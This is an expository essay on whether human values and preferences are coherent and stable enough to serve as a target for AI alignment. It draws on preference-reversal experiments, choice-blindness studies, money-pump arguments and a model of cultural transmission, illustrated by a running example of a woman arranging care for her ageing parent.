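# Are Human Values Well-Defined? Social Shaping, Incoherent Preferences and the Target of AI Alignment

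## What “human values” means and what a target for AI requires

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or believe is right. Its researchers often state that aim using the phrase “human values”, which implies that people have values and that those values are definite enough for a machine to act on. The second assumption is open to doubt, because what people say they value varies with their upbringing, the institutions they live under, who is listening and how the question is worded.

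Suppose a woman named Mara has an ageing parent who can no longer live alone. In a survey, she says that grown children should take in an ageing parent. She tells a friend that she dreads doing so. When shown a price list, she picks a care home. If she then asks an AI assistant to help arrange her parent's care, which of these three answers should it follow? An assistant that followed the survey answer would help her move her parent into her home, and one that followed her choice from the price list would book the care home. One that followed what she told her friend might look for an alternative to both. The developers of each assistant could claim that it follows Mara's values.

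### Values, norms and three kinds of preference

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006, revised 2022) adds that preferences are subjective, because they belong to somebody, and comparative, because they need two things to compare, whereas “good” can apply to one thing alone. A stated preference is one that the person reports in a survey, a rating or a conversation. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from the person's choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choice and to drop all reference to mental states. Under that definition, Mara's pick from the price list would settle what she prefers, and her dread would be irrelevant. According to the entry, economists largely did not follow him. An idealised preference is what a person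 would prefer under better conditions, such as fuller information and more reflection.

Values and norms differ from preferences. A value is a standard that a person uses to judge options and to give reasons for preferring one. A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor to make a similar distinction between preferences, which depend on how a person currently understands the options, and values, which are the criteria she chooses by. A preference can therefore change while the value behind it stays the same. For example, Mara may favor the care home because she cares about her parent's safety, then turn against it for the same reason when she learns that it has only one nurse on duty at night.

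These terms make Mara's three answers look less like a contradiction. In the survey, she endorsed a norm for grown children in general rather than ranking options for her own parent, and people can sincerely endorse a norm while hoping they never have to follow it. What she tells her friend is closer to a stated preference, but dread is a feeling, and a person can dread an option and still rank it first. Her choice from the price list reveals a preference among the options on that list, at those prices. If the list offered only care homes, her choice reveals nothing about whether she would rather take her parent in. Nobody has observed her idealised preference. Perhaps, after visiting two homes and asking her parent, she would want carers who come to the house, an option that none of her three answers mentions.

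An alignment target is what designers want an AI system to act in accordance with. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six candidates: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Mara might instruct the assistant to find the cheapest care home. She presumably does not intend one four hours' drive away, and her interests may lie in something she has not thought to ask for, such as keeping her job. Revealed preferences have drawn the most criticism. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. A person forms an adaptive preference by adjusting her wants to restricted options, as Mara would if years without affordable help had taught her to stop wanting it. The position paper *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), which tabulates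 Gabriel's objections, adds that people also have preferences about how others behave. Mara's survey answer expresses such a preference, and it is far from obvious that her assistant should act on it when her brother asks for advice.

### What a single ranking has to satisfy

Much of economics and decision theory would describe Mara more simply, with a utility function. This function assigns a number to every option, with higher numbers for the options she prefers. Economists once thought the numbers measured pleasure, but since the early twentieth century they have started from a person's preferences and treated the function as a record of them. A utility function is useful to a designer because a system that had Mara's would only need to find the option with the highest number. But she has such a function only if her preferences form a single ranking, which requires four conditions.

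Completeness requires that, for any two options, Mara prefers one or is indifferent between them. Real rankings have gaps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts by how they might close. With more facts or thought, a gap may close in exactly one way, as when Mara has not yet visited the homes. Other gaps could close in several ways, and nothing about her so far determines which. Still others will not close, because the person cannot compare the considerations on a common scale; Mara may be unable to weigh her parent's company against her own health. An assistant can help with missing facts, but when she cannot weigh the considerations against each other, any ranking it writes down for her is invented.

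Transitivity requires that if Mara ranks one option at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third. Suppose she prefers taking her parent in to paying for visiting carers because she values closeness, prefers visiting carers to the care home because they cost less, and prefers the care home to taking her parent in because she needs sleep. Each preference is reasonable, but together they form a cycle, so whichever option she picks, she prefers another. The standard argument that there is something wrong with such preferences is the money pump. If Mara will pay a small fee for each swap to an option she prefers, a broker can move her from the care home to visiting carers, then to taking her parent in, then back to the care home, and she will have paid three fees to end up where she started. The argument assumes that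 she pays every time, regardless of her earlier swaps, but a person who noticed the pattern would presumably stop.

The third condition is that she gives the same answer to equivalent questions. If "putting your parent in a home" and "arranging round-the-clock nursing care" describe the same place at the same price, she must rank them alike. Formal treatments tend to obscure this requirement because their letters stand for options rather than descriptions of options. The last condition is stability over time. A person may change her mind without being irrational, but a designer who records Mara's preferences in spring and ships a system that acts on them in autumn is relying on them to stay the same. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) warns that values and preferences are not necessarily stable or easy to elicit. Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to report or show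 their preferences.

For a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity guarantee that suitable numbers exist. The other two conditions ensure that the same numbers apply however the question is worded and whenever it is asked. A person's preferences are incoherent if they do not fit one complete, consistent ranking across questions, contexts or times. Mara's three answers do not prove that her preferences are incoherent, because they answer three different questions. To prove that, she would have to give opposed rankings of the same options when given the same facts.

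### Four charges that often run together

People who doubt that human values could serve as a target for AI tend to move between four claims: that a person's values are incoherent, that other people have shaped them, that the evidence doesn't settle what they are, and that values differ from person to person. Each claim can be true without the others, and each raises a different problem for alignment.

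If Mara's preferences are incoherent, no utility function represents them, and a system that maximises one will override some of her answers in favour of others, which means someone has decided which answers count. She may still have preferences worth serving, because incoherence can be local. Her choices between the care home and the spare room may be inconsistent even if she always firmly ranks both above leaving her parent alone. Incoherence also does not affect targets that are not rankings, such as a list of things the assistant must never do.

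The claim that other people have shaped Mara's values is about how she came to hold them. Perhaps she learned from her grandmother that children take their parents in. Shaping does not entail incoherence, since a strict enough upbringing might even have given her a perfectly consistent ranking. Discounting a value because other people shaped it requires a further argument, since everyone learned what they value from somewhere. For a designer, the practical consequence is that the target, Mara's values, can change, and an assistant she talks to every day may help change them.

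Underdetermination means that an observer cannot tell from Mara's behaviour how she ranks her options, even if her ranking is complete and stable. Her pick from the price list could reflect a wish to save money, a belief that nurses do the job better than she would, or embarrassment at haggling in front of the salesman. An observer who cannot distinguish these explanations will make mistakes as soon as the prices change. The remedy is better evidence, or a system that stays uncertain about what she wants and asks. Gabriel raises a problem that better evidence would not solve. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer the goal that would explain observed behaviour, could at best establish what people pursue, and people can be mistaken in what they pursue.

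People can also disagree, even when each person's preferences are coherent. Mara's brother, for example, may consistently rank the care home last. This is not a problem for an assistant that serves only Mara, but it is when the siblings share the assistant, or when a company trains one model for millions of users. The company then needs a way to decide whose ranking prevails, or to do without a common ranking. Gabriel regards this as the central problem for theorists, and he looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than the true morality.

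### From judgements to a training signal

Gabriel divides alignment into a technical part, how to build a system that reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, what it ought to do. He doubts that engineers can solve the technical part first and add the values afterwards, because the method they choose may limit which values they can add. For instance, a system that learns by maximising a reward suits a morality based on producing the best outcomes more readily than one based on individual rights. The technical problem arises in language models because their basic training teaches them to predict how a text continues, and a good prediction need not be a helpful or safe answer. So developers give the model a prompt and ask a person which of two outputs is better. They use many thousands of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the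 kind of output that people picked. They then adjust the language model until its outputs score well. Some newer methods use the comparisons without a separate reward model.

How to interpret disagreement between raters depends partly on the instructions they receive. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) sorts datasets by whether the designers name particular traits, such as honesty, or simply ask which output is better, and by whether they define their terms in detailed guidelines or leave the meaning to the raters. Under strict guidelines, disagreement counts as error, but designers who want to record a range of opinion treat the same disagreement as the data they need. The dataset alone doesn't show whether a disagreement is an error or a difference of opinion.

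Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how often alignment researchers say what they mean by values. They began with four much-cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. After ranking these by citations and discarding any that used “value alignment” only in passing, they kept 94. Two of five co-authors read each paper against a rubric of 13 questions, including whether it defines or describes value, whether it recognises one value or several, whether it treats values as preferences or principles and as fixed or changing, and whether it says whose values they are. The first draft of the rubric had no question about definitions, because the team had assumed that papers on value alignment would discuss values.

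Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the 94 papers (about 74) neither defined nor described values. 82% (about 77) used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% started from principles. The counts in parentheses are estimated from the percentages, because Smart and colleagues published no raw counts for these questions. They also report that 91% of the papers named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow, and that 53% treated values as static.

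The finding about definitions is the less reliable of the two main results. Annotators agreed on that question 75% of the time, but two people who each answered “no” at random in 79% of cases would agree about two thirds of the time. On preferences and principles they agreed in 85.5% of cases, and that agreement holds up better after allowing for chance. The sampling also favours the result, because papers that cite the founding work on learning from human feedback will mostly use that method. Smart and colleagues are themselves unsurprised that 87% of the sample maximises some utility function, since this is built into the method. Still, the study establishes fairly well that substituting preferences for values was normal practice in the most cited work of this tradition up to 2024.

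Some alignment work still treats human values and preferences as interchangeable. In the call for papers for the alignment track of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, the organisers open with systems that align with “human values”, then ask under the first topic how to model “human preferences” (quoted in the Language Log post *Alignment*). A research brief by IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, says that most widely used AI systems rest on the same assumption, that matching people's preferences will also capture their values. The brief bases this claim on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), which argues that people construct preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences are at most a proxy for the target.

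### Is the vagueness useful?

The forum post *Don’t use the phrase “human values”* argues for dropping the phrase altogether. Among its objections is that the phrase leaves unclear which humans it refers to, and whether it means them as they are now or as they would be after reflection. Its strongest objection is that the phrase blurs what people prefer with what is morally good. A writer can go from the fact that people want something to the conclusion that an AI system ought to bring it about, without arguing for that step. The post recommends naming whose preferences one means, and under what conditions, and writing “moral goodness” when one means that.

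A reply, *the ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug*, defends the vague term for two reasons. The first is tactical. If a specific target is named, newcomers will argue about it instead of the harder problem of how to aim a mind at any target at all. That may be true, but it is a reason to change the subject, and readers who miss the tactic will take the phrase at face value, as one commenter objected. The better reason is that people seem to have something in them that is not a preference, a goal, a feeling or a moral belief, and that nobody yet understands well enough to define. A placeholder keeps the question open, while an early definition might fix on the wrong thing. Another commenter doubted that “preferences” would be any clearer, because when someone goes to a shop for food and finds it closed, it is uncertain whether the preference was for the shop or for the food.

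This defence of the phrase is persuasive for research on how human motivation works, but it does not carry over to building a system. Kirk and colleagues point out that “alignment” can stay abstract only until someone collects data, when the designers must decide which behaviours matter and who interprets them. In one project they describe, the designers left this to the raters, asking them how far an edited response improved on the original “in terms of alignment with human values”. Each rater had to decide what the phrase meant, and the scores do not show which meaning they chose.

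## Evidence that one person's preferences do not fit together

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people's preferences are coherent by asking them to rank the same options more than once. When a person's rankings disagree, the person may have made a random error, have no preference between some of the options, have preferences that depend on context, or have lasting preferences that conflict. Anyone who wants to act on the person's preferences would need to respond differently in each case.

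If the cause is random error, Mara has a ranking but sometimes misreports it because she is tired or ticks the wrong box. If she answers enough times, most of her answers will match the ranking. If her preferences are incomplete, she has no ranking of the two options, but she will still pick one when a form requires it, and may pick the other next week. If her preferences depend on context, her ranking changes systematically with the question. She might favour the care home whenever she is asked about monthly costs, and the spare room whenever she is asked how her parent would spend the day. If she has a settled conflict, she knowingly holds two opposed rankings and, on reflection, will give up neither. Averaging many answers works well against random error, but it would hide any of the other problems.

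### Preference reversals

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value, which is the average result of playing a bet many times. One pair looked like this:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
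| Safer bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should not ask less for it than for the riskier one. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, yet in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier bet. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. When students chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 6% of the time.

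Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether slips could explain these reversals. Suppose each answer reflects one true preference, which favours the safer bet with probability *p*, and people make mistakes at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. The observed frequencies then determine the value of *p*(1 − *p*). That product cannot exceed 0.25, its value when *p* is one half, but the data from their three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. Even with *p* set to one half, slips should produce both kinds of reversal equally often, but in the first experiment one kind made up 42.5% of all responses and the other 3.1%. The model assumes that people are no more error-prone about one kind of bet than the other. A model without that assumption would fit better, but an error that nearly always runs in the same direction is hardly random. The students were not indifferent between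 the bets either, since those who reversed had rated their original preference as strongly as those who stayed consistent.

The first experiment involved no real gambling, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another in which 14 students played the bets for money. Each student chose from every pair three times and was reminded of the earlier answers before the last round. To discourage students from overstating their prices, the experimenter drew a counteroffer at random and bought the bet for that amount if it was at least the student's price. Asking for more than the bet was worth to them could therefore only make students miss a good sale. Six students still reversed their preferences every time they could, and five did so sometimes.

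In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, the pair repeated the experiment at a casino in Las Vegas. For one pair of bets, gamblers chose each bet about equally often, but about 88% of them set a higher price on the riskier one. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher. A gambler's choice was therefore almost no help in predicting which bet he would price higher.

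Preference reversals threatened economists' theory of choice. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments that they described as “designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics”. They drew up 13 objections, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They added money incentives, let people say that they were indifferent, controlled for income and for the order of the questions, and tested whether people set prices as if they were bargaining. The reversals persisted, to Grether and Plott's surprise, as Slovic (1995) recounts in *The Construction of Preference*. Grether and Plott even found reversals more common with incentives than without, although later work has questioned the measure behind that comparison.

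A reversal could mean that a person's preferences run in a circle, or that the price she names for a bet does not match what the bet is worth to her when she chooses. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, devised a way to tell these explanations apart. Their participants reversed at the usual rate, between 40% and 50%, but only 10% of the reversals involved a circle. The other 90% came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing. In nearly two thirds of the reversals, people had overpriced the riskier bet, meaning they would have taken the price they named over the bet. So preference reversals are mainly evidence against the condition that equivalent questions get the same answer, and only weak evidence against transitivity.

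Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that a person naming a price for a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. An experiment that used 49 pairs of bets and asked for buying prices supports this explanation. The more the riskier bet's prize exceeded the safer one's, the more people priced the riskier bet higher, but the size of the prize didn't affect which bet they chose. The amounts they could lose affected their choices but not their prices. Fewer people reversed their preferences in this experiment, which also fits the explanation, because people ask much more for a risky ticket they own than they would pay to get one.

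The same reversal occurs without gambling. When Tversky and colleagues offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one. The effect is stronger when the prize and the answer are both in dollars. In another experiment, replacing money prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and dinners cut reversals from 41% to 24%. If the same holds for Mara, asking what she would pay for each arrangement will draw her attention to costs she might weigh less heavily if asked where her parent should live.

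### What an answer reports

Slovic borrows three views of what surveys and choices measure from Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler. The first is that people have values as they have a body temperature, and report them as best they can, perhaps with some bias. The second is that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third is that people often construct their preferences while they answer, so they had no finished ranking to report before the question. Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third view best.

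Preference reversals are hard to square with direct knowledge, at least for unfamiliar gambles, since someone who knows the multiplication table gives the same product however the question is asked. It is harder to decide between biased reporting and construction. A defender of biased reporting could say that choices show people's true preferences and that prices distort them. But as Slovic points out, "overpricing" only names a gap between two answers. It doesn't show that the choice is the accurate one. In earlier work, Slovic had people adjust pairs of options, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until the two were equally good. If the options were really equal, the same people should have picked at random when they later chose between them. Instead, they tended to pick whichever was better on the quality they considered more important.

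Constructed preferences need not be arbitrary, however. The size of the prize systematically affected prices, as the size of the possible loss did choices. A person who builds each answer from the same few concerns can answer different questions differently and still give much the same answer when a question is repeated. Mara might have no ready-made ranking of care arrangements but still care, in every conversation, about her parent's safety, her own sleep and the cost. An assistant would be wrong to treat her latest choice as a finished ranking or to conclude that she had no concerns to serve.

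### Choice blindness

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested how well people know their own moral opinions, using a survey that secretly altered itself. They recruited 160 people walking through a park in Sweden. Each rated 12 statements on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Of these participants, 81 rated general principles, such as whether a society should put citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The other 79 rated concrete issues then in the news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

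The survey was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the board, the slip stuck there and exposed statements that meant the opposite of the ones they had rated, while their ratings stayed in place. Someone who had strongly agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to strongly agree that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. The experimenter also restated each position as a question (“so you do agree that…?”), which gave participants who had skimmed the page a second chance to object.

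Participants caught 41% of the altered answers on the spot, usually saying that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. They caught 34% of the changes on principles and 49% on concrete issues. Afterwards, a few more said that something had seemed wrong. Of all participants, 69% missed at least one of their two altered answers. These figures exclude ratings at the midpoint, which have no opposite. People with firmer ratings noticed more often, but even at the very ends of the scale nearly a third of the changes went unnoticed. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general noticed no more changes than the rest.

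Many participants also defended the altered answers as their own. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of these defences. Based on the raters' unanimous judgements, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that these people had no real opinions, since it would mean that half the Swedish population had no views on the most visible moral issues of the day. Another explanation is that a mark on your own survey is decent evidence of what you think, and many people can make a reasonable case for either side of a hard question. If so, their arguments are unreliable reports of what they believe, but don't show that they believe nothing. The simplest explanation for the two in five changes that people corrected is that those participants held a view the altered page contradicted.

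The study did not test whether the reversed opinions lasted, but a similar experiment on faces did include a follow-up. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had 32 people in Singapore pick the more attractive face from each of 20 pairs. In five trials, the computer then showed the rejected face as if it had been the choice and asked for an explanation. Participants objected immediately in only 17% of these trials, but 75% of participants had reported a problem by the end of the session, so the measured rate of "blindness" depends heavily on when people are asked. The swap also narrowed the gap in rated attractiveness between the chosen and rejected faces that day, to 0.38 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.68 in trials where people only chose. About two weeks later, among the 25 who rated the faces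 again, the gaps were 0.55 and 0.54, so the original preferences had come back. This was a small sample rating strangers' faces, and moral opinions may behave differently.

### How much of the disorder is noise?

Some of the apparent instability in survey answers comes from relying on single questions. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) argued in *The Strength of Issues* that American voters' opinions look unstable largely because each survey item measures them badly, and that averaging many items on one issue reveals much steadier views. Suppose that half of the variation in answers to one question is random error. Then answers from two interviews will correlate at only 0.5 even if nobody changes their mind, and anyone who saw only that question would think that people had changed their minds a great deal. If we average *k* such questions with independent errors, the correlation rises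 to 0.5*k* / (1 + 0.5(*k* − 1)), which is about 0.91 for ten questions.

Averaging cancels errors only if they point in different directions. If all ten questions mention the cost of care, the average will measure very precisely what Mara says when someone mentions cost. Averaging would not remove preference reversals either, since the average of many inflated prices is still inflated.

Transitivity has also held up better than some early experiments suggested. In 1969 Tversky reported that some people preferred each gamble in a series to the next, but the last to the first. He thought they were ignoring small differences in one feature of the gambles until these added up to a large one. He also observed that people do not always choose the same way when they face the same choice repeatedly, which complicates the test. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober showed in *Transitivity of preferences*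 (2011) that someone whose rankings are all transitive can still look intransitive if those rankings vary from one occasion to the next.

Suppose Mara wakes up with one of three rankings, each on a third of her days:

- taking her parent in, then visiting carers, then the care home
- visiting carers, then the care home, then taking her parent in
- the care home, then taking her parent in, then visiting carers

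Over many days, she will choose taking her parent in over visiting carers, visiting carers over the care home, and the care home over taking her parent in, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle even though her preferences on any single day did not. Real cycles can still be detected, because a transitive ranking can contain at most two of these three preferences. If she only switches between such rankings, the three frequencies cannot add up to more than 2. If she had made each choice three quarters of the time, they would add up to 2.25, and varying moods could not explain her choices.

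Regenwetter and colleagues applied this kind of test to many of the studies that claimed to have found intransitive choices, and concluded that the data were consistent with transitive preferences. Tversky's original pattern has also been hard to reproduce, and *Risky decision making* notes that few individuals showed it in later attempts. But the debate continues. Data that fit a mixture of transitive rankings do not prove that people have such rankings, and *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses how long people take to choose, along with how often they choose each option, to separate cycles in preferences from noise. The result of Regenwetter and colleagues is also of limited use to a designer who wants one utility function for Mara, because it keeps her preferences transitive by letting her ranking change.

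Economists also measure consistency by how far a person's choices depart from maximising any utility function. Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a large sample of Dutch adults a series of budgets to divide between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. If someone buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, and later buys the other when she could have afforded the first with money to spare, no single ranking fits both purchases. The score is the fraction to which one must shrink her budgets to remove all such contradictions, so 1 means perfect consistency. Scores were fairly high on average but varied widely, and people with more education and income tended to score higher. But these choices all took the same form, so someone who scored 1 could still reverse her preferences when asked to name a price instead of choosing.

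Preferences may also settle with practice. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) tested this with unpleasant noises, a domain in which nobody has any experience. The noises varied in loudness, length and the reward for listening. In therial, 84 students made 45 choices between pairs of noises, hearing the one they picked each time, and then rated all the noises. Among students who had first sampled the noises without choosing, 35% of the early choices contradicted the final ratings, compared with 21% of the last ones. Part of this fall may only reflect that the last choices were made closest in time to the ratings. Before the 45 choices, some students had practised on easy pairs, in which one noise was better in one respect and equally good in the other two, while others had practised on pairs that required real trade-offs. The easy pairs left students more certain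 of their preferences, but there is no sign that they made them more consistent, so confidence is a poor guide to whether a preference has settled.

Markets can have a stronger effect. According to Slovic, two teams of economists, including Cox and Grether in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), eliminated reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) more cautiously describe Cox and Grether's result as a reduction. Either way, people can learn to price a bet in line with their choices. The experiments do not show whether people discovered a preference they already had or learned a new one. Mara, by contrast, will probably choose care for an ageing parent only once or twice in her life, with little feedback on the option she turned down.

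### Options that a person cannot rank

Some gaps in a person's ranking may remain however much practice they have. The philosopher Ruth Chang has developed the small-improvement argument, which tries to show that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. Suppose that Mara has visited the care home and thought hard about taking her parent in, and that she prefers neither. The care home then lowers its fee by ten dollars a month. She certainly prefers the cheaper place to the same place at the old price, but she still does not prefer it to taking her parent in. If she had ranked the two original options exactly equal, the discount should have made her prefer the care home. So she was not indifferent between them, and her ranking has a gap.

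The inference that a small improvement would make one of two equally good options better relies on transitivity, which few people reject. If the home at the old price is exactly as good as the spare room, and the cheaper home is better than the home at the old price, then the cheaper home must be better than the spare room. A more common objection is that Mara has a ranking but cannot tell what it is, because she is weighing considerations too crudely to notice ten dollars. That explains many everyday cases, but it is less convincing when she knows all the relevant facts and the difficulty is how much her parent's company counts against her own health, because it is unclear what fact about her would make one answer correct. Other philosophers reply that "better" is vague, so in borderline cases it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that one option is better. Chang argues that such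 options can still be compared, because they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

An assistant could apply this test when Mara hesitates by asking whether a modest discount would decide the matter. If it would, she was close to indifferent, and either choice serves her about equally well. If it would not, the assistant has no grounds for treating the options as equal, and a choice it forces her to make is weak evidence of what she would choose next week. People with incomplete preferences can therefore give inconsistent answers that reflect no underlying ranking, but their preferences are not contradictory in themselves, because lacking a preference is different from holding two opposed ones.

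### Does the money pump give a reason to change?

When preferences do contradict each other, the money pump is supposed to show that they need repair. Applied to Mara's cycle (taking her parent in over visiting carers, visiting carers over the care home, and the care home over taking her parent in), the argument has these premises:

1. Mara's preferences form this cycle.
2. For each swap to an option she prefers, there is a fee small enough that she would still prefer to pay it and swap.
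3. She accepts any swap that she prefers at the moment of the offer.
4. Someone could offer her the swaps in order.
5. Having her original arrangement minus the fees is worse, by her own standards, than having it and keeping the money.
6. Preferences are irrational if acting on them would leave a person with something worse, by her own standards, than she could have had.

Foresight alone is not enough to protect Mara, although premise 3 looks weak if she can see the cycle coming. Suppose she has arranged to take her parent in, and a broker tells her in advance that he will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one. First he will let her pay a small fee to keep her current arrangement for good. If she refuses, he will offer visiting carers for free, and if she refuses that, the care home for free. If she refuses all three, she keeps her arrangement at no cost.

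Mara reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would choose the care home because she prefers it to taking her parent in. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between visiting carers and the care home, and would choose the carers. So at the first offer, the alternative to paying is visiting carers, and she prefers taking her parent in, even after a small fee. She therefore pays to take her parent in, an option she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

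She can escape this by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and keeping to that resolution. Whether this is rational is disputed, because she would have to refuse the last offer even though she preferred it to what she had. But the resolution would change how she acts on her preferences without changing the preferences themselves. If it works, the argument gives her a reason to adopt a policy about swaps, but not a reason to have a coherent ranking. The same goes for incomplete preferences. If Mara gives up the discounted care home to take her parent in, and then gives up that arrangement for the same home at full price, she has lost the discount without ever choosing something she liked less than what she held. A rule against accepting an option worse than one she has already given up would prevent this without requiring her to rank company against health.

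Premise 4 is weak in practice. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that the shortcuts people use when pricing bets may save effort and give results nearly as good as the best, as long as the world is not arranged to exploit them. Brokers who know someone's cycle are rare, although a salesman with a record of the person's past choices might come close. But repeated switching can lose money even without a broker. If Mara keeps moving her parent from one arrangement to another and loses a deposit each time, her losses add up whether or not anyone is exploiting her.

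A deeper problem with Premise 6 is that Mara's own standards are in question. By those standards, the final loss is bad, but each swap that led to it was acceptable, and the argument includes no reason to rank the first judgement above the others. Even if the first judgement does outrank them, Mara could stop the pump by dropping her preference for closeness, for low cost or for sleep, and the prospect of losing money is not a reason to drop one rather than another.

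After the experiment with real money, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students about their reversals. If gentle persuasion didn't change a student's answers, they demonstrated a money pump. Suppose a student had priced the riskier bet at 600 points and the safer one at 400, but had said he preferred the safer one. The experimenter would sell him the riskier bet for 600, exchange it for the safer one, and buy that back for 400. The student would have lost 200 points, and the same trades could be repeated. Six students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after seeing the pump. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they really felt about the bets.

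The nine who changed did so under increasing pressure from an interviewer, so their answers are not good evidence of what calm reflection would produce. The two who refused are the closest these experiments come to a settled conflict. They also had a fair objection to the pump. The prices they had named were what they would accept for a ticket they owned, and people usually pay less for a ticket than they would demand for it, so a student could decline the opening purchase without retracting any earlier answer. The pump gives a person with cyclic preferences a reason to watch for trades that lose her money and return her to where she started. If Mara asked an assistant to make her preferences consistent, it could show her where she stood to lose, but to make them consistent it would have to decide, or get her to decide, whether to give less weight to closeness, money or sleep.

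## How family, culture and institutions form preferences

When Mara compares care arrangements, she weighs closeness to her parent, money and her own sleep. She did not invent these concerns or the weight she gives them. In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Bowles (1998) quotes three psychologists who observe that people are born with a few likes and dislikes, such as a liking for sweet tastes and a dislike of pain, and acquire nearly all the others. Bowles adds that people mostly pick up their preferences as they would an accent, and seldom choose them to reach a goal.

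People acquire preferences and norms from parents, peers, teachers and others through cultural transmission. Mara's mother may have told her that children take their parents in, or Mara may simply have grown up with a grandmother living in the house. Later she had classmates whose grandparents lived elsewhere, and teachers with views of their own. *Cultural Transmission and Religion* treats religious leaders and institutions separately because they spread beliefs deliberately and from a centre. An AI assistant that people consult every day could become another influence. Since all these influences act on a child at once, a theory of transmission has to combine them.

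### A model of transmission

Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, do this with two numbers. In their model, everyone has one of two traits, and each parent has one child, who starts with neither. With probability *d*, which depends on the parent's effort, the child takes on the parent's trait at home. Otherwise the child copies a randomly chosen member of the population, who might be a teacher or a peer. If a share *q* of the population has the parent's trait, the child ends up with it with probability

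*d* + (1 − *d*)*q*.

Suppose that 20% of people believe that grown children should take in their parents. Parents in this minority pass on their view half the time (*d* = 0.5), and parents in the majority pass on theirs a tenth of the time (*d* = 0.1). When parents fail, the child copies a random member of the population. A minority child then keeps the belief with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so minority children who keep it make up 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the next generation. A majority child picks up the belief with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which adds 0.8 × 0.18 = 14.4%. The minority's share rises from 20% to 26.4%, and more than half of the believers in the next generation have parents who disagree with them.

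In general, a trait's share changes in one generation by *q*(1 − *q*) times the difference between the two groups' values of *d*. If those values never changed, the minority in this example would exceed half the population in the fourth generation and eventually absorb everyone. Effort alone therefore explains how one group takes over, but not how two groups coexist. For both to persist, parents must try less hard as their own trait becomes more common, as Bisin and Verdier (2023) explain in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*.

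The 2001 model explains why parents might do so. It assumes that parents care about their children but judge the children's choices by their own preferences, which Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy. A mother who believes in taking elderly parents into the home will be sorry if her daughter grows up to prefer care homes, even if the daughter is content. But her effort makes a difference only if her daughter would otherwise have copied someone with the other trait, which has probability 1 − *q*. Let *V* be how much she minds that outcome, and let the burden of an effort *d* be *d*²/2. Her best effort is then *d* = (1 − *q*)*V*. The rarer her belief is, the more effort she makes, because her daughter is less likely to pick it up from other people.

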